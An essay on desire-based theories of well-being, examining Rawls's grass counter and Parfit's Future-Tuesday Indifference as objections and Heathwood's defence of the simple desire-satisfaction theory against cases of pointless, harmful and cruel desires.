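# Rawls's grass counter and Parfit's Future-Tuesday Indifference as objections to desire-based theories of well-being

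## What desire theories of well-being say

Desire theories of well-being hold that a life goes well for a person to the extent that she gets what she wants. In Plato, Callicles defends a version of this idea and Socrates argues against him, and historians often read Thomas Hobbes as an early adherent. But according to *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), the idea became established only in the twentieth century, first and most firmly among economists. Two imagined cases have since become stock objections to it. John Rawls describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and Derek Parfit describes a man who does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday.

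### The question

"Well-being", or "welfare", has a narrower sense in this debate than in ordinary talk. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, Roger Crisp explains it as what is ultimately "good for" a person, rather than good in some other way. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for its recipients, but whether it is good for the donor is still an open question.

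A theory of well-being is about what is good or bad for people in itself, whereas a house fire or clean water makes people worse or better off only through its effects. How well a person fares is also distinct from how good the world is. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, points out that some people think the world would be better if the wicked fared badly, which makes sense only if the two are different. Well-being is also distinct from excellence and from morality, since someone can lead an upright life that brings her no benefit. A desire theorist can therefore agree that a life is trivial, ugly or cruel and still hold that it went well for the person who lived it. A reader who finds an imagined life bad may need to ask which of these kinds of badness she has noticed.

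The standard classification of theories of well-being comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He distinguished hedonistic theories, desire-fulfilment theories and objective list theories. The case of a woman whose friends deceive her about what they think of her, and who never finds out, illustrates how these theories differ.

- A hedonist holds that the best life for someone is the happiest one. If the deceit never alters how she feels, it costs her nothing.
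- For a desire theorist, it is bad for her because she wants not to be deceived. It makes no difference that she is unaware of it.
- An objective list theorist holds that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of bad things includes being deceived, and his good things include knowledge and the awareness of true beauty.

The desire theorist and the objective list theorist reach the same verdict about this woman but disagree about why. The desire theorist holds that deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while the objective list theorist thinks its badness explains why they do not want it. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, favours the objective list theorist's order of explanation. He argues that people want to write a great novel because they think doing so is good, rather than thinking it good because it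 would satisfy a desire. This is persuasive about novels but less so about ice cream, where it is hard to name anything that makes pistachio good for the person who orders it apart from her wanting or liking it.

### The simplest theory

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the desire theory and begins by setting out the plainest form it could take. A desire, on his account, is always a desire that something be the case. A satisfaction occurs when a person wants something to be the case and it is; a frustration occurs when she wants it to be the case and it is not. No feeling of satisfaction need come with it. The theory then has three parts. Every satisfaction of a basic desire is good in itself for the person, and every frustration of one is bad in itself. A satisfaction is worth as much as the desire is intense, and a frustration costs the same amount. The value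 of a life for the person who lives it is the sum:

*well-being = total intensity of satisfied basic desires − total intensity of frustrated basic desires*

A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Heathwood wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies, so the desire to hear them is the one that matters to his welfare. Restricting the theory to basic desires makes sense because someone who wants snow in the mountains solely for a skiing trip gains nothing from the snow if she has to cancel the trip. But the restriction has some trouble with a case Heathwood mentions in his survey of the theory, in which a father wants to see A's on his son's report card. The A's seem good for the father when they come, yet his desire for them may be merely a desire for a means.

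A woman has three basic desires that bear on her Saturday: to swim in the sea (intensity 6), to finish a novel (4) and not to be cold (3). She also wants to catch the nine o'clock bus, but only because it goes to the beach, so that desire doesn't count. If she goes to the beach, she swims but leaves the novel unfinished and gets cold, so the day scores 6 − 4 − 3 = −1. If she stays at home, she misses the swim but finishes the novel and keeps warm, so the day scores −6 + 4 + 3 = +1. Staying at home therefore gives her the better day, even though her strongest desire goes unfulfilled. The swim would still have been good in itself for her, but going would have frustrated two desires with a greater combined intensity.

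The units are arbitrary, as Parfit noted of such sums, because staying at home would still score highest if every number were multiplied by ten. But the strengths of different desires must be comparable. The example also assumes that the three desires and their satisfactions or frustrations last equally long, because Heathwood counts duration as well as intensity. It also assumes that the woman still wants each thing when it comes, a condition called concurrence. Not every desire theorist adds up desires in this way. Parfit found it more plausible to consider only a person's desires about her whole life, or about some large part of it.

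The sum depends only on how strong a person's desires are and whether she gets their objects. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, discusses a case of Dale Dorsey's in which this seems to be a fault. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests and become one, or she can take a pill that replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be the pilot she already is. If each desire has intensity 8, each option scores 8, and the theory seems to imply that she has no self-interested reason to prefer the tests, though most people think she has one. Yu replies that a realistic Faith would also want to keep the desires that are central to who she is, and would not want a drug to rearrange them, so the pill frustrates desires that the tests do not. But if the theory includes concurrence, this reply helps only where those further desires survive the pill.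 Desire theorists often argue as Yu does. Before they accept a verdict about an imagined person, they ask what else she would have to want.

### Why people hold it

The theory is appealing partly because it lets different lives be good for different people. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, compares a man who likes working with his hands and enjoys mechanical problems with a clumsy man who finds such problems maddening. A mechanic's life is good for the first and bad for the second, and a desire theorist can explain the difference without deciding whether repairing cars is a worthy occupation. The theory also accounts for people who value something else above feeling good. Parfit uses James Griffin's example of Freud, who near the end of his life refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. It is hard to insist that the euphoria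 would have been better for him.

Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment also supports desire theories. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while she lay plugged in and unaware of it. Many people think she would be missing something. A desire theorist can explain this by saying that she wanted to write a novel and has not written one.

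Economists had a more practical motive. Pleasure is hard to measure, and harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe choices. In 1920, A. C. Pigou still took welfare to consist in states of consciousness, which he proposed to measure indirectly, through money and the desires it expresses. According to Heathwood, later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself, where Pigou had used it as a sign of welfare. In 1977, John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of a person's good "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". This history explains the theory's popularity better than it supports the theory, because the fact that economists can measure something is no evidence that it is what makes a life go well.

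The most important philosophical argument for desire theories comes from Peter Railton. He wrote in 1986 that what is valuable for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Denying this, he argued, would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement resonance. Heathwood illustrates it with Henry, who reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life and dutifully masters a textbook on insects. He does not care that he has this knowledge, he never will, and it has no practical use. If Henry is no better off for it, then whether knowledge is good for a person must depend at least partly on her attitudes.

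It is less clear how much support resonance gives to desire theories in particular. On the usual reading, a thing is good for someone only if she values that very thing. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, objects that infants, cats and dogs do not seem able to value anything, yet an infant's happiness is surely good for it. He also imagines an adult who constantly enjoys herself, eating, dancing and reading, but never values the enjoyment. On the strict reading, her life contains no well-being at all, which is hard to believe. Fanciullo would require only that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the thing that is supposed to be good for her. He thinks hedonists and objective list theorists should accept this looser requirement too. If he is right, Railton's thought rules out counting something as good for a person who has no positive feeling in connection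 with it, but does not by itself show that the desire theory is better than its rivals.

### Necessary and sufficient

Even on the strict reading, resonance supplies only one of the two claims a desire theorist needs. It implies that something can be good for a person only if she has a favourable attitude toward it, but it does not imply that getting whatever she wants is good for her. Henry's case bears only on the first claim. The simple theory includes both, since it counts all basic desires and nothing else. Bruckner separates the two claims and defends a weaker form of the second, on which wanting something creates a defeasible presumption that getting it is good for the person.

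The strange cases are meant to show that getting what one wants is not sufficient for benefiting from it. The grass counter wants to count grass and does so, but the critic denies that this does him any good. Someone could fully accept what Railton says and still agree with the critic, by holding that a person must care about a thing to benefit from it and that the thing must also meet some further standard.

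Ordinary examples do not show whether the desire theory is true. Bruckner first illustrates the theory with a cool glass of water on a hot day, which is certainly good for the person who wants it. But the water is also pleasant and good for her health, so we cannot tell from the example which of these facts makes her better off. Heathwood describes an argument for the theory that takes account of this difficulty. It starts from the claim that getting what one wants is at least one good thing, moves to the stronger hypothesis that it is the only one, and then looks for cases that would falsify the hypothesis. A natural test is a case in which someone gets what he wants but nothing else that might make his life good. On this way of arguing, how secure the theory is depends on how well it can answer cases like the grass counter.

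### Whose desires, and what they are for

The theory described so far is actualist: it counts the desires a person in fact has. An idealised theory counts the desires she would have if she were informed and thinking clearly. In an example of Heathwood's, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. An idealised theory disregards his desire, on the assumption that he would lose it if he knew about the allergy. An actualist theory counts eating the pie as good in itself for him but bad overall, because the illness would frustrate many of his other desires. Both theories therefore imply that he should leave the pie alone. They differ when a person's desires would change with more information but acting on them now would frustrate none of her other desires. An idealised theory also has to specify how much information, and of what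 kind, a desire must survive in order to count.

A theory of welfare is also distinct from a theory of reasons. A reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief, a desire or an act, such as the fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life (Parfit 2001). Subjectivism about reasons is the view that what a person has reason to do depends on her desires or aims. It fits naturally with a desire theory of welfare, and there is an argument from one to the other: if people only ever have reason to satisfy their desires, and always have some reason to do what is good for them, then what is good for them must consist in satisfying their desires. But Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, argues that a person can accept the desire theory of welfare and reject subjectivism about reasons. She might think that she has reason to order the pistachio because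 it would be good for her, and that her desire explains only why it would be good for her. She might also think that she has reason to pull a drowning child out of a pond whatever she happens to want. An argument that refutes subjectivism about reasons may therefore not refute the desire theory of welfare. Parfit (1984) introduced Future-Tuesday Indifference in a book that has, according to its introduction, what we have reason to do as one of its main subjects, and using the case against a theory of well-being requires a further premise.

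## What Rawls and Parfit wrote

Rawls and Parfit invented these cases for purposes other than objecting to desire theories of well-being. Rawls used the grass counter to defend a definition of a person's good, and he concluded that counting grass was good for the man. Parfit used Future-Tuesday Indifference to argue that some desires are irrational, and he did not say how well life went for the man in his example.

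### Goodness as rationality

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is mainly about the principles of a just society, and its account of a person's good has a supporting role. Rawls asks which principles people would choose in an imagined "original position", where they do not know their own talents, social class or aims. To choose, they need some idea of what would be good for them. Rawls supposes that they would want liberty, opportunity, income and self-respect, because people generally need these things to form and carry out a plan of life, whatever the plan is. A definition of a person's good that does not favour some aims over others therefore helps his argument.

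Rawls calls his account "goodness as rationality". A person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose with "deliberative rationality", which means roughly knowing the relevant facts and having thought carefully about the consequences. Their good as a whole consists in carrying out this plan successfully, and particular things are good for them as parts of it. The account is therefore similar to an idealised desire theory, although Rawls speaks of whole plans where desire theorists usually speak of desires.

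Rawls says the definition is purely formal. It alone doesn't settle whether rational people will plan for friendship or for stamp collecting, so he adds some general facts about human beings. People have needs of varying urgency, and abilities that mature and respond to training. They also depend on one another, so societies encourage and reward some plans more than others. The last fact he adds is a claim about motivation, the Aristotelian Principle.

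According to Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, other things being equal, people enjoy using the abilities they have developed, and they enjoy it more the further they have developed the ability or the more complex its use. People who can do both generally prefer chess to checkers and algebra to arithmetic. Rawls took the name from Aristotle's remarks on enjoyment, but noted that Aristotle never states the principle outright. He describes activities as forming chains, in which each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some more. People tend to move up the chains they have started on until the strain of further training cancels out the extra enjoyment, or until going higher would take time and energy from something they like better. That is why most people tie their shoelaces in a simple way, though a prisoner with long empty days might develop a more elaborate method.

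Rawls gives informal evidence for the principle, citing the spontaneous play of children and animals and the way games and religious practices grow more intricate over time. He also thinks natural selection would have favoured creatures that fit the principle. He admits that it may have "the ring of a philosopher's principle", and he treats it only as a strong tendency, which fear of failure or other inclinations can override. He uses it to explain why the things people commonly regard as good, such as affection, meaningful work, knowledge and the making of beautiful objects, have a large place in rational plans. But if Rawls needs a psychological generalisation to get these familiar answers, his definition may not support them if the generalisation is false.

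### The grass counter

Rawls asks the reader to imagine someone whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in geometrically shaped areas such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and has unusual skills, since he makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. These details make the grass counter a clear exception to the Aristotelian Principle, because he can do difficult mathematics but enjoys only counting. A man who could do nothing harder than count might enjoy counting because it stretched his abilities, which would fit the principle.

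Rawls thinks that anyone who met such a man would be surprised and would try out other hypotheses. Perhaps the man is neurotic, acquired an aversion to human company early in life, and counts grass to avoid dealing with people. If so, he would have no basic desire to count. Rawls rules this out by stipulating that it is the man's nature to enjoy counting and nothing else, and that there is no feasible way to alter his condition. A rational plan for him will then centre on counting, and this "establishes that it is good for him".

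The argument does not use the Aristotelian Principle. A person's rational plan depends partly on what he can enjoy and whether he can change it. For most people, the Aristotelian Principle describes some of these facts, and their plans make room for demanding activities. The grass counter's plan is different because the facts about him are different, but the method of finding it is the same. Rawls says he mentions this "fanciful case" only to show that the definition could be correct even if the principle were false. Without the principle, he would lose his explanation of why human beings value the things they do, but he could still say what is good for each of them.

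Rawls's verdict is about a man who enjoys nothing but counting grass and cannot come to enjoy anything else, so the man's only alternative to counting is a life without pleasure. If a treatment could give him a taste for music and friendship, a rational plan for him might well begin with it, and Rawls could agree that the treatment would make him better off.

Rawls says that his definition "forces us to admit" that counting is the man's good, so he seems to have expected some reluctance. He gives no argument for this verdict apart from the definition, and he regards it as something we can accept. A reader who finds the verdict absurd can instead reject the definition and conclude that a person's good is not whatever his rational plan makes it. The later objection to desire theories uses the case this way.

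### Future-Tuesday Indifference

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares theories about what people have most reason to do. According to the Self-interest Theory, which he wants to refute, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. According to the Present-aim Theory, a person's reasons depend on what he wants at the time of acting. Parfit distinguishes three versions of this theory. The Instrumental version takes people's desires as they are and allows criticism only of their choice of means. The Deliberative version bases reasons on what someone would want if he knew the relevant facts, was thinking clearly and was free from distorting influences. On the Critical version, which Parfit defends, some desires are irrational in themselves and give no good reason for acting, and others may be rationally required.

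The Critical version conflicts with a view that goes back to David Hume. Hume held that reasoning concerns only truth and falsity. Since a desire cannot be false, he concluded that it is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief. He added that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, and that a desire may be irrational because it provides no reason to act. He uses "irrational" more broadly than most people do, to mean open to any degree of rational criticism.

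Someone who holds the Deliberative version might answer that nobody who was thinking clearly would want the world destroyed to save his finger. Parfit thinks this does not help. If the answer is meant as a definition of clear thinking, its defender must first decide which desires are irrational, which concedes the point at issue. If it is a prediction about people, it is hard to know whether it is true. Even if it were true, Parfit thinks a complete theory of rationality should cover desires that we merely hope nobody would have. Anyone who expects an idealised desire theory to filter out every strange desire by adding information faces the same difficulty.

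Parfit is quite tolerant of strange desires. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks neither attitude is irrational. Many people cannot bear the sound of squeaking chalk but do not mind very similar squeaks, which he considers odd but not irrational. He also approves of a whim he takes from Thomas Nagel, wanting there to be parsley on the moon just because one likes the idea. He thinks the charge of irrationality is most plausible against secondary preferences, those about which pains and pleasures to undergo. Even there, someone might choose the worse of two pains as a penance, to toughen himself, or because he thinks suffering will make him wise, so Parfit needed an example that excluded such reasons.

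Parfit's example is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about possible pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. During each Tuesday, however, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. Suppose the operation would involve 100 units of pain on Tuesday or 5 on Wednesday. On Monday he gives the Tuesday pain no weight, so he compares 0 with 5 and chooses Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he is in agony and minds it as much as anyone else would.

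Parfit then rules out mistakes that might explain the choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more and that he will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that might justify his indifference, which is "a bare fact" about him. Parfit argues that the man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason, so the man's preference is irrational even though it rests on no false belief.

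### The bias towards the near

Parfit expected some readers to say that a preference so bizarre is not worth discussing. He answers by comparing it with attitudes closer to ordinary life. People with the extremely common bias towards the near care more about the nearer future, and may knowingly choose a worse pain in a few weeks over a lesser pain this afternoon. Parfit also invents a bias towards the next year, which he places between the bias towards the near and Future-Tuesday Indifference. A man with this bias cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. Three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time then count as one and a half weeks, so he prefers them to two weeks of pain in eleven months.

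Parfit finds the invented bias towards the next year harder to defend than the common bias towards the near. People who are biased towards the near care less about a pain the further away it is, so their concern at least varies with the feature they cite. The man who favours the next year draws a line between the fifty-second week and the fifty-third, where little changes. Parfit gives a similar example about concern for other people, in which someone gives generously to victims of fires and floods within a mile of his home but not to those a quarter of a mile beyond. He concludes that concern is most clearly irrational when it depends on a purely positional property and draws an arbitrary line. The Tuesday man's attitude is therefore an extreme form of a bias whose other forms are easier to recognise in ourselves.

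The comparison also served Parfit's attack on the Self-interest Theory. According to the British Academy's memoir *Derek Parfit*, he was already planning a book on whether concern for one's own future is specially rational when he applied for a research fellowship in 1973. In his 1983 lecture *Rationality and Time*, Parfit describes the bias towards the near in more detail. People discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, which makes their preferences reverse. In March someone prefers a greater reward in June to a lesser one in May, but by the end of April he prefers the lesser one. Parfit also imagines a painful treatment that will be half as painful if the patient waits a year for new equipment. If the patient's concern also drops by half over a year, he now cares about the postponed treatment only a quarter as much as he would about immediate treatment, though he may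 still want the treatment now because he would otherwise dread it all year.

Parfit imagines Proximus, who has this bias, knows all the facts and does not regret it. A self-interest theorist must say that Proximus is irrational, since he often postpones a pain knowing that this will make it worse. The best argument against him is that a later pain is no less painful. But as Parfit points out, someone else's pain is no less painful either, so the argument would also count against caring more about one's own pain than about other people's. This is a problem for the Self-interest Theory and does not bear on which theory of well-being is correct.

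In the same lecture, Parfit imagines the self-interest theorist quoting Rawls, who had written that "mere temporal position" is no reason to favour one moment over another. Rawls could therefore treat the two imagined men differently. The grass counter enjoys something odd, but his plan may give equal weight to every part of his life. The Tuesday man's plan gives no weight to Tuesdays because of their position in the week, so by Rawls's standard it would presumably be a bad plan, whatever he enjoys.

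Parfit discussed the case again in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995). He said that he wanted to show there are straightforward truths about what we have reason to want, and that it is better to begin with simpler and less controversial reasons than those of ethics. This helps to explain why his example is about pain. He again compared Future-Tuesday Indifference with the bias towards the near, and called it only "more obviously arbitrary". He was also firmer about the bias towards the near than in his 1984 book, where he had said that it is perhaps defensible to care less now about a pain because it is remote. In the interview he claimed that remoteness is no reason at all to postpone an ordeal.

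By then Parfit also gave desires a smaller role as a source of reasons. On the Critical version of the Present-aim Theory, what a person has most reason to do is still usually whatever would best fulfil those of his desires that are not irrational. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), Parfit holds that desires never provide reasons, and that our reasons come from whatever makes the things we want worth achieving. In *On What Matters* (2011), he moved from agony on future Tuesdays to all future agony, and claimed that everyone has a reason to want to avoid it. This claim is the basis of his Agony Argument, which Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), takes to be Parfit's favourite argument against subjectivism about reasons. To the objection that every actual person does want to avoid future agony, Parfit replied that many believers in Hell tried to stop sinning only when they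 fell ill and Hell seemed near, so he was still using the bias towards the near to connect his imagined cases to real people.

### Anscombe's saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains an earlier, related case. Anscombe imagines someone telling another person that he wants a saucer of mud. The listener will probably ask what it is for. If told that it is not for anything, the listener may take the speaker for a fool, or may try to find out what seems desirable about the mud, such as whether it is a symbol of something or a delight to have. Anscombe argues that we cannot understand someone as wanting a thing at all unless he sees some good in it. She was not asking whether he would be better off with the mud or whether it is irrational to want it.

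Rawls and Parfit both put their imagined men through something like Anscombe's questioning. Rawls considers whether his man is neurotic, and Parfit considers whether his has false beliefs about pain, time or personal identity. Rawls's grass counter can answer that he enjoys counting, which would satisfy Anscombe's questioner. The man who wants parsley on the moon also has a satisfactory answer if he likes the idea of it. The Tuesday man can explain why he wants to avoid pain on a Wednesday, but not why he does not mind the prospect of it on a Tuesday. In this respect he is closer to the man with the mud than the grass counter is, so it is a mistake to treat the two cases as a single objection from silly desires.

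### How later versions differ

Parfit himself used the grass counter as an objection to desire theories of well-being. In the appendix on what makes someone's life go best, he describes a man who "wants to spend his life" counting blades of grass. The man knows he could instead make great progress in some especially useful part of applied mathematics, but he prefers to go on counting. Parfit's target is what he calls the Success Theory, a desire theory that counts only a person's desires about his own life. He argues that if this theory covers every imaginable case, it could imply that counting is better for the man than achieving great and useful results.

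Parfit's version of the case differs from Rawls's in ways that affect how it strikes a reader. Rawls wrote that counting was the man's only pleasure, whereas Parfit wrote about what the man wants and prefers and did not mention enjoyment. A hedonist could agree that counting is good for Rawls's man, because it is all he enjoys. A reader of Parfit's version may picture someone who counts compulsively without enjoying it. Parfit also leaves out Rawls's stipulation that the man could not change.

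Parfit also changes the role of the mathematics from a source of fees and a sign of the man's intelligence to a great career that he turns down. A career of useful discoveries would benefit many other people, so a reader who thinks the man should choose it may be responding to that, or to the waste of talent, rather than to what would be good for him. If Rawls's stipulations still hold, he would get no pleasure from the discoveries. To use the case against the desire theory, a critic must then believe that a joyless life of achievement would be better for the man himself than an enjoyable life of counting. Some people believe this, but it is a much stronger claim than that counting grass is a silly way to spend one's time.

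Later philosophers have often treated Rawls's case as only about desire. Heathwood, for example, discusses it as a problem about pointless desires. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, departs further from the original by leaving out the pleasure entirely and discussing reasons rather than well-being. He mentions a desire to "robotically count blades of grass" alongside a desire to be in agony without enjoying it, and argues that subjectivists about reasons must give such desires the same significance as an equally strong desire to avoid agony.

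Parfit's own case has changed too. In the 1995 interview he said that the man does not care at all about what will happen to him on future Tuesdays, but left out that on Tuesday itself the man cares in the normal way. Someone who knew only this version could easily imagine a person for whom Tuesday's pain never matters, even while he feels it. Chappell adds that the man knows he will regret his choice and does not care about the regret either. Parfit's original description does not mention regret, though it is natural to expect it from someone who wakes up to an agonising operation that he booked himself. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the man's psychology. In one of them, his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the decision.

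These details matter when a critic uses the case against a desire theory of well-being. Parfit asked whether the man's preference on Monday is irrational, but the critic needs to show that the theory counts the Tuesday operation as better for him than the Wednesday one. A desire theory that counts all of a person's desires must also count his desire on Tuesday, during the operation, for the agony to stop.

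## The argument from pointless and harmful desires

Critics of desire theories usually present the grass counter alongside other people who seem to gain nothing, or even to lose, by getting what they want. Heathwood, who defends the simple theory against these critics, puts all their examples into one argument:

1. There are defective desires, meaning desires whose satisfaction does not make the person better off.
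2. If an actualist desire theory is true, there are no defective desires.
3. Actualist desire theories are therefore false.

Many philosophers accept the argument. Robert Adams regards the problem as "the gravest disadvantage of the theory", and James Griffin calls the objection overwhelming. The examples used to support it vary. One person wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted, another avoids the dentist out of weakness of will, and a third wants to be miserable. Others want things that are pointless or cruel, or that they would never have wanted without advertising.

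In some examples, Heathwood agrees that getting what one wants is bad for the person, and argues that the desire theory already implies this. In others, he maintains that the person does benefit, and tries to explain why we are reluctant to admit it.

### Desires that backfire

Suppose a man's desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 5, and drinking from the river would give him an illness that frustrates other desires with a total intensity of 20. If he drinks, he scores 5 − 20 = −15. If he stays thirsty, he scores −5. The theory therefore implies that he is better off by 10 if he does not drink.

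Heathwood explains this result by distinguishing two ways in which something can be bad for a person. It is bad all things considered if his life would be worse for him with it than without it. It is intrinsically bad if, of two lives that are otherwise alike, the one that contains it is worse for him. The drink is bad all things considered because of the illness. To judge whether it is intrinsically bad, we must leave out the illness and compare only the few minutes after the man's choice. He spends them either with a wet throat, scoring +5, or with a parched one, scoring −5. It is hard to deny that those minutes go better for him if he drinks.

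The argument from defective desires therefore fails in the river case. If a defective desire is one that is bad to satisfy all things considered, the second premise is false, because the theory allows many such desires. If it is one that is bad to satisfy in itself, the man's thirst is not defective.

Heathwood gives the same account of a man who knows he needs a tooth drilled but does not want it done. If he stays at home, he will have toothache and be unable to eat the foods he likes, and these frustrations outweigh the pain he avoids. But if he were going to die just after the appointment time either way, he would be better off skipping it and doing something he really wanted to do, so his desire to avoid the drill is harmful only because of its later effects.

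Desires that come from advertising are more varied. Heathwood imagines watching infomercials late at night until he wants above all to own a vacuum-powered haircutting device. Such a desire is often gone by the time the parcel arrives. Henry Sidgwick called the objects of such desires "Dead Sea apples", and on a theory that includes concurrence, getting them is not a benefit. If the buyer still wants the device but has wrecked his budget to get it, the purchase may be bad for him all things considered. If he can afford it and stays pleased with it, Heathwood thinks he is better off, however the desire arose. Some may object that he does not "really" want the device. Heathwood replies that this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of his others, which the theory already takes into account.

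Parfit describes an artificial desire that is harder to deal with. He offers to inject the reader with an addictive drug that will make her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. He will also give her ample supplies, so she can always satisfy the desire at once. Requiring concurrence doesn't help, because she still wants the injection when she gets it. If the morning desire has an intensity of 9 and her wish not to be an addict has an intensity of 4, each day adds 5 to her welfare, so the simple theory implies that she should accept the offer. Parfit thinks few people would accept it.

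Heathwood does not discuss this case in his defence of the simple theory. In his later survey, he suggests that a desire theorist could count only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person, not mere dispositions to get them. The addict is disposed to take the drug, but taking it may not appeal to her. This answer seems promising, but it gives up the claim that satisfying any basic desire is a benefit. If some cravings are excluded, a critic can reasonably ask whether the desire to count grass should be excluded too.

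### Pointless and cruel desires

If the grass counter wants only to count grass, he can do it all day without frustrating any other desire. A critic therefore has to claim that the desire itself is defective, and Heathwood denies that any desire is defective in itself.

In one of Heathwood's milder examples, he sits in a dentist's waiting room for an hour, enjoying the Muzak, while his twin listens to a Mozart piano concerto through headphones. Their desires to hear their music are equally strong, and they enjoy it equally. Heathwood admits that a taste for Muzak may be a disadvantage in the long run, since he may get bored with it and never want it as intensely as his twin wants Mozart. Someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets, though, may be better off with the cheaper taste. But it is hard to see why Heathwood should be worse off than his twin during that hour just because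 his music is worse.

This is convincing about an hour of Muzak, but the grass counter spends his whole life counting. Heathwood himself calls an afternoon spent tossing a ball against a wall "quaint" and a lifetime of it "pathetic". On the simple theory, satisfactions add up, so if each afternoon with the ball is as good for someone as an afternoon of anything else he wants equally, a lifetime of such afternoons is as good as a lifetime of the alternative. A critic could accept what Heathwood says about the waiting room but deny that the value of a life is the sum of its satisfactions, on the grounds that a good life requires more than a long series of good afternoons.

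Heathwood also asks what it means to call an activity pointless. Counting grass does not fail as a means to something else, because the man wants to do it for its own sake. It isn't morally bad either. If "pointless" meant morally neutral, then playing the piano, collecting stamps and climbing rocks would also be pointless. Someone might answer that these have a point because they are fun, but counting grass can be fun too. The best suggestion left is that counting grass lacks excellence, and that human beings ought to pursue excellent things. Heathwood has some sympathy with this idea, but he thinks excellence and welfare are separate scales for ranking a life, and that the grass counter ranks low only on excellence. He adds that we would probably harm the man by preventing him from counting.

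Stopping Rawls's man from counting grass would probably harm him, but a hedonist can say so too, since he enjoys nothing else. The harm also doesn't show that he is as well off as he would have been with other desires. If someone can eat only porridge, it is cruel to take it away, but he might still have been better off with a normal diet.

Cruel desires raise the question more sharply. Fred Feldman imagines a terrorist who hates children and wants above all to see them suffer. He devotes his life to a successful campaign of terror. The simple theory implies that his life is going very well for him, and Heathwood accepts this implication.

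Heathwood first separates this claim from similar-sounding ones. In 1903 G. E. Moore used an example of base pleasures to argue against a hedonist theory of value. Heathwood adapts the argument to desire theories by imagining people who satisfy their strongest desires through perpetual bestiality. According to the adapted argument, a desire theorist has to call this heaven and agree that everyone should work to bring it about. Heathwood replies that a theory of welfare implies only that these people are well off, not that their situation is good or that anyone ought to create it. In the same way, someone can think that the terrorist is well off and also think that this is terrible and that we must stop him.

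Heathwood also offers a positive argument for his verdict, suggesting that we are outraged partly because the terrorist is doing well despite being such a horrible person. If the terrorist were not doing well, we would not have this injustice to resent. *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Heathwood 2005), his doctoral dissertation, connects welfare with justice more generally. On at least one conception of justice, people should get the amount of something that they deserve, and he thinks that this something is welfare. On that conception, anyone who insists that the terrorist is badly off is saying that the terrorist already has something like what he deserves.

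This is a good argument against the view that cruelty makes the terrorist's life go badly for him. It is less effective against someone who says only that he gains nothing from the satisfaction of his cruel desires. Such a critic can agree that the terrorist is unjustly well off, because he is free, healthy and delighted with his success. To test the desire theory, we would have to hold the delight constant. Two men might watch films of suffering children with equal pleasure, when one man's films are real and the other's were staged by actors. The simple theory implies that the first man is better off, because the children he wants to suffer really do. The real films are horrifying because of what happened to the children, but it is hard to find any further injustice in the benefit that the first man supposedly gets from their suffering.

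A desire theorist can answer that we should treat these men like the woman whose friends deceive her. If deception is bad for her because she doesn't have the friendships she wants, it should also be bad for the man with the staged films. The critic then has to explain why getting what one really wants matters for her but not for him. Presumably the critic would say that friendship is worth wanting and children's suffering is not, but that explanation goes beyond desire theories.

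Some desire theorists accept even more extreme examples. In *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, Lukas (2010) defends a theory much like Heathwood's but without the concurrence requirement. He describes a man who has enslaved everyone on earth for his own benefit, and says that such a life might be ugly, immoral and a disaster for the world and still be very good for the man.

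### Could any example refute the theory?

Heathwood considers the complaint that no example could ever count against the desire theory if its defenders can attribute whatever seems wrong with a life to its lack of excellence, dignity or virtue. He answers that philosophers who write about well-being routinely separate it from these other values, and that his concept of welfare still has a role in ethics because a person has a reason to bring about whatever would be good for her. He accepts that, as a result, the grass counter and the terrorist both have reason to do what they do.

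The dissertation also gives us a way to check these verdicts, although Heathwood does not use it for this purpose. He points out that many ordinary moral ideas involve welfare. Charity improves the welfare of people in need, and selfishness is excessive concern for one's own. A neighbour who let the grass counter use her lawn would seem to be doing him a kindness. If he missed a friend's funeral to finish counting a park, it would be natural to call him selfish, which suggests that he was serving his own interests. These examples support the view that counting benefits him, but they don't show that it benefits him as much as the theory implies.

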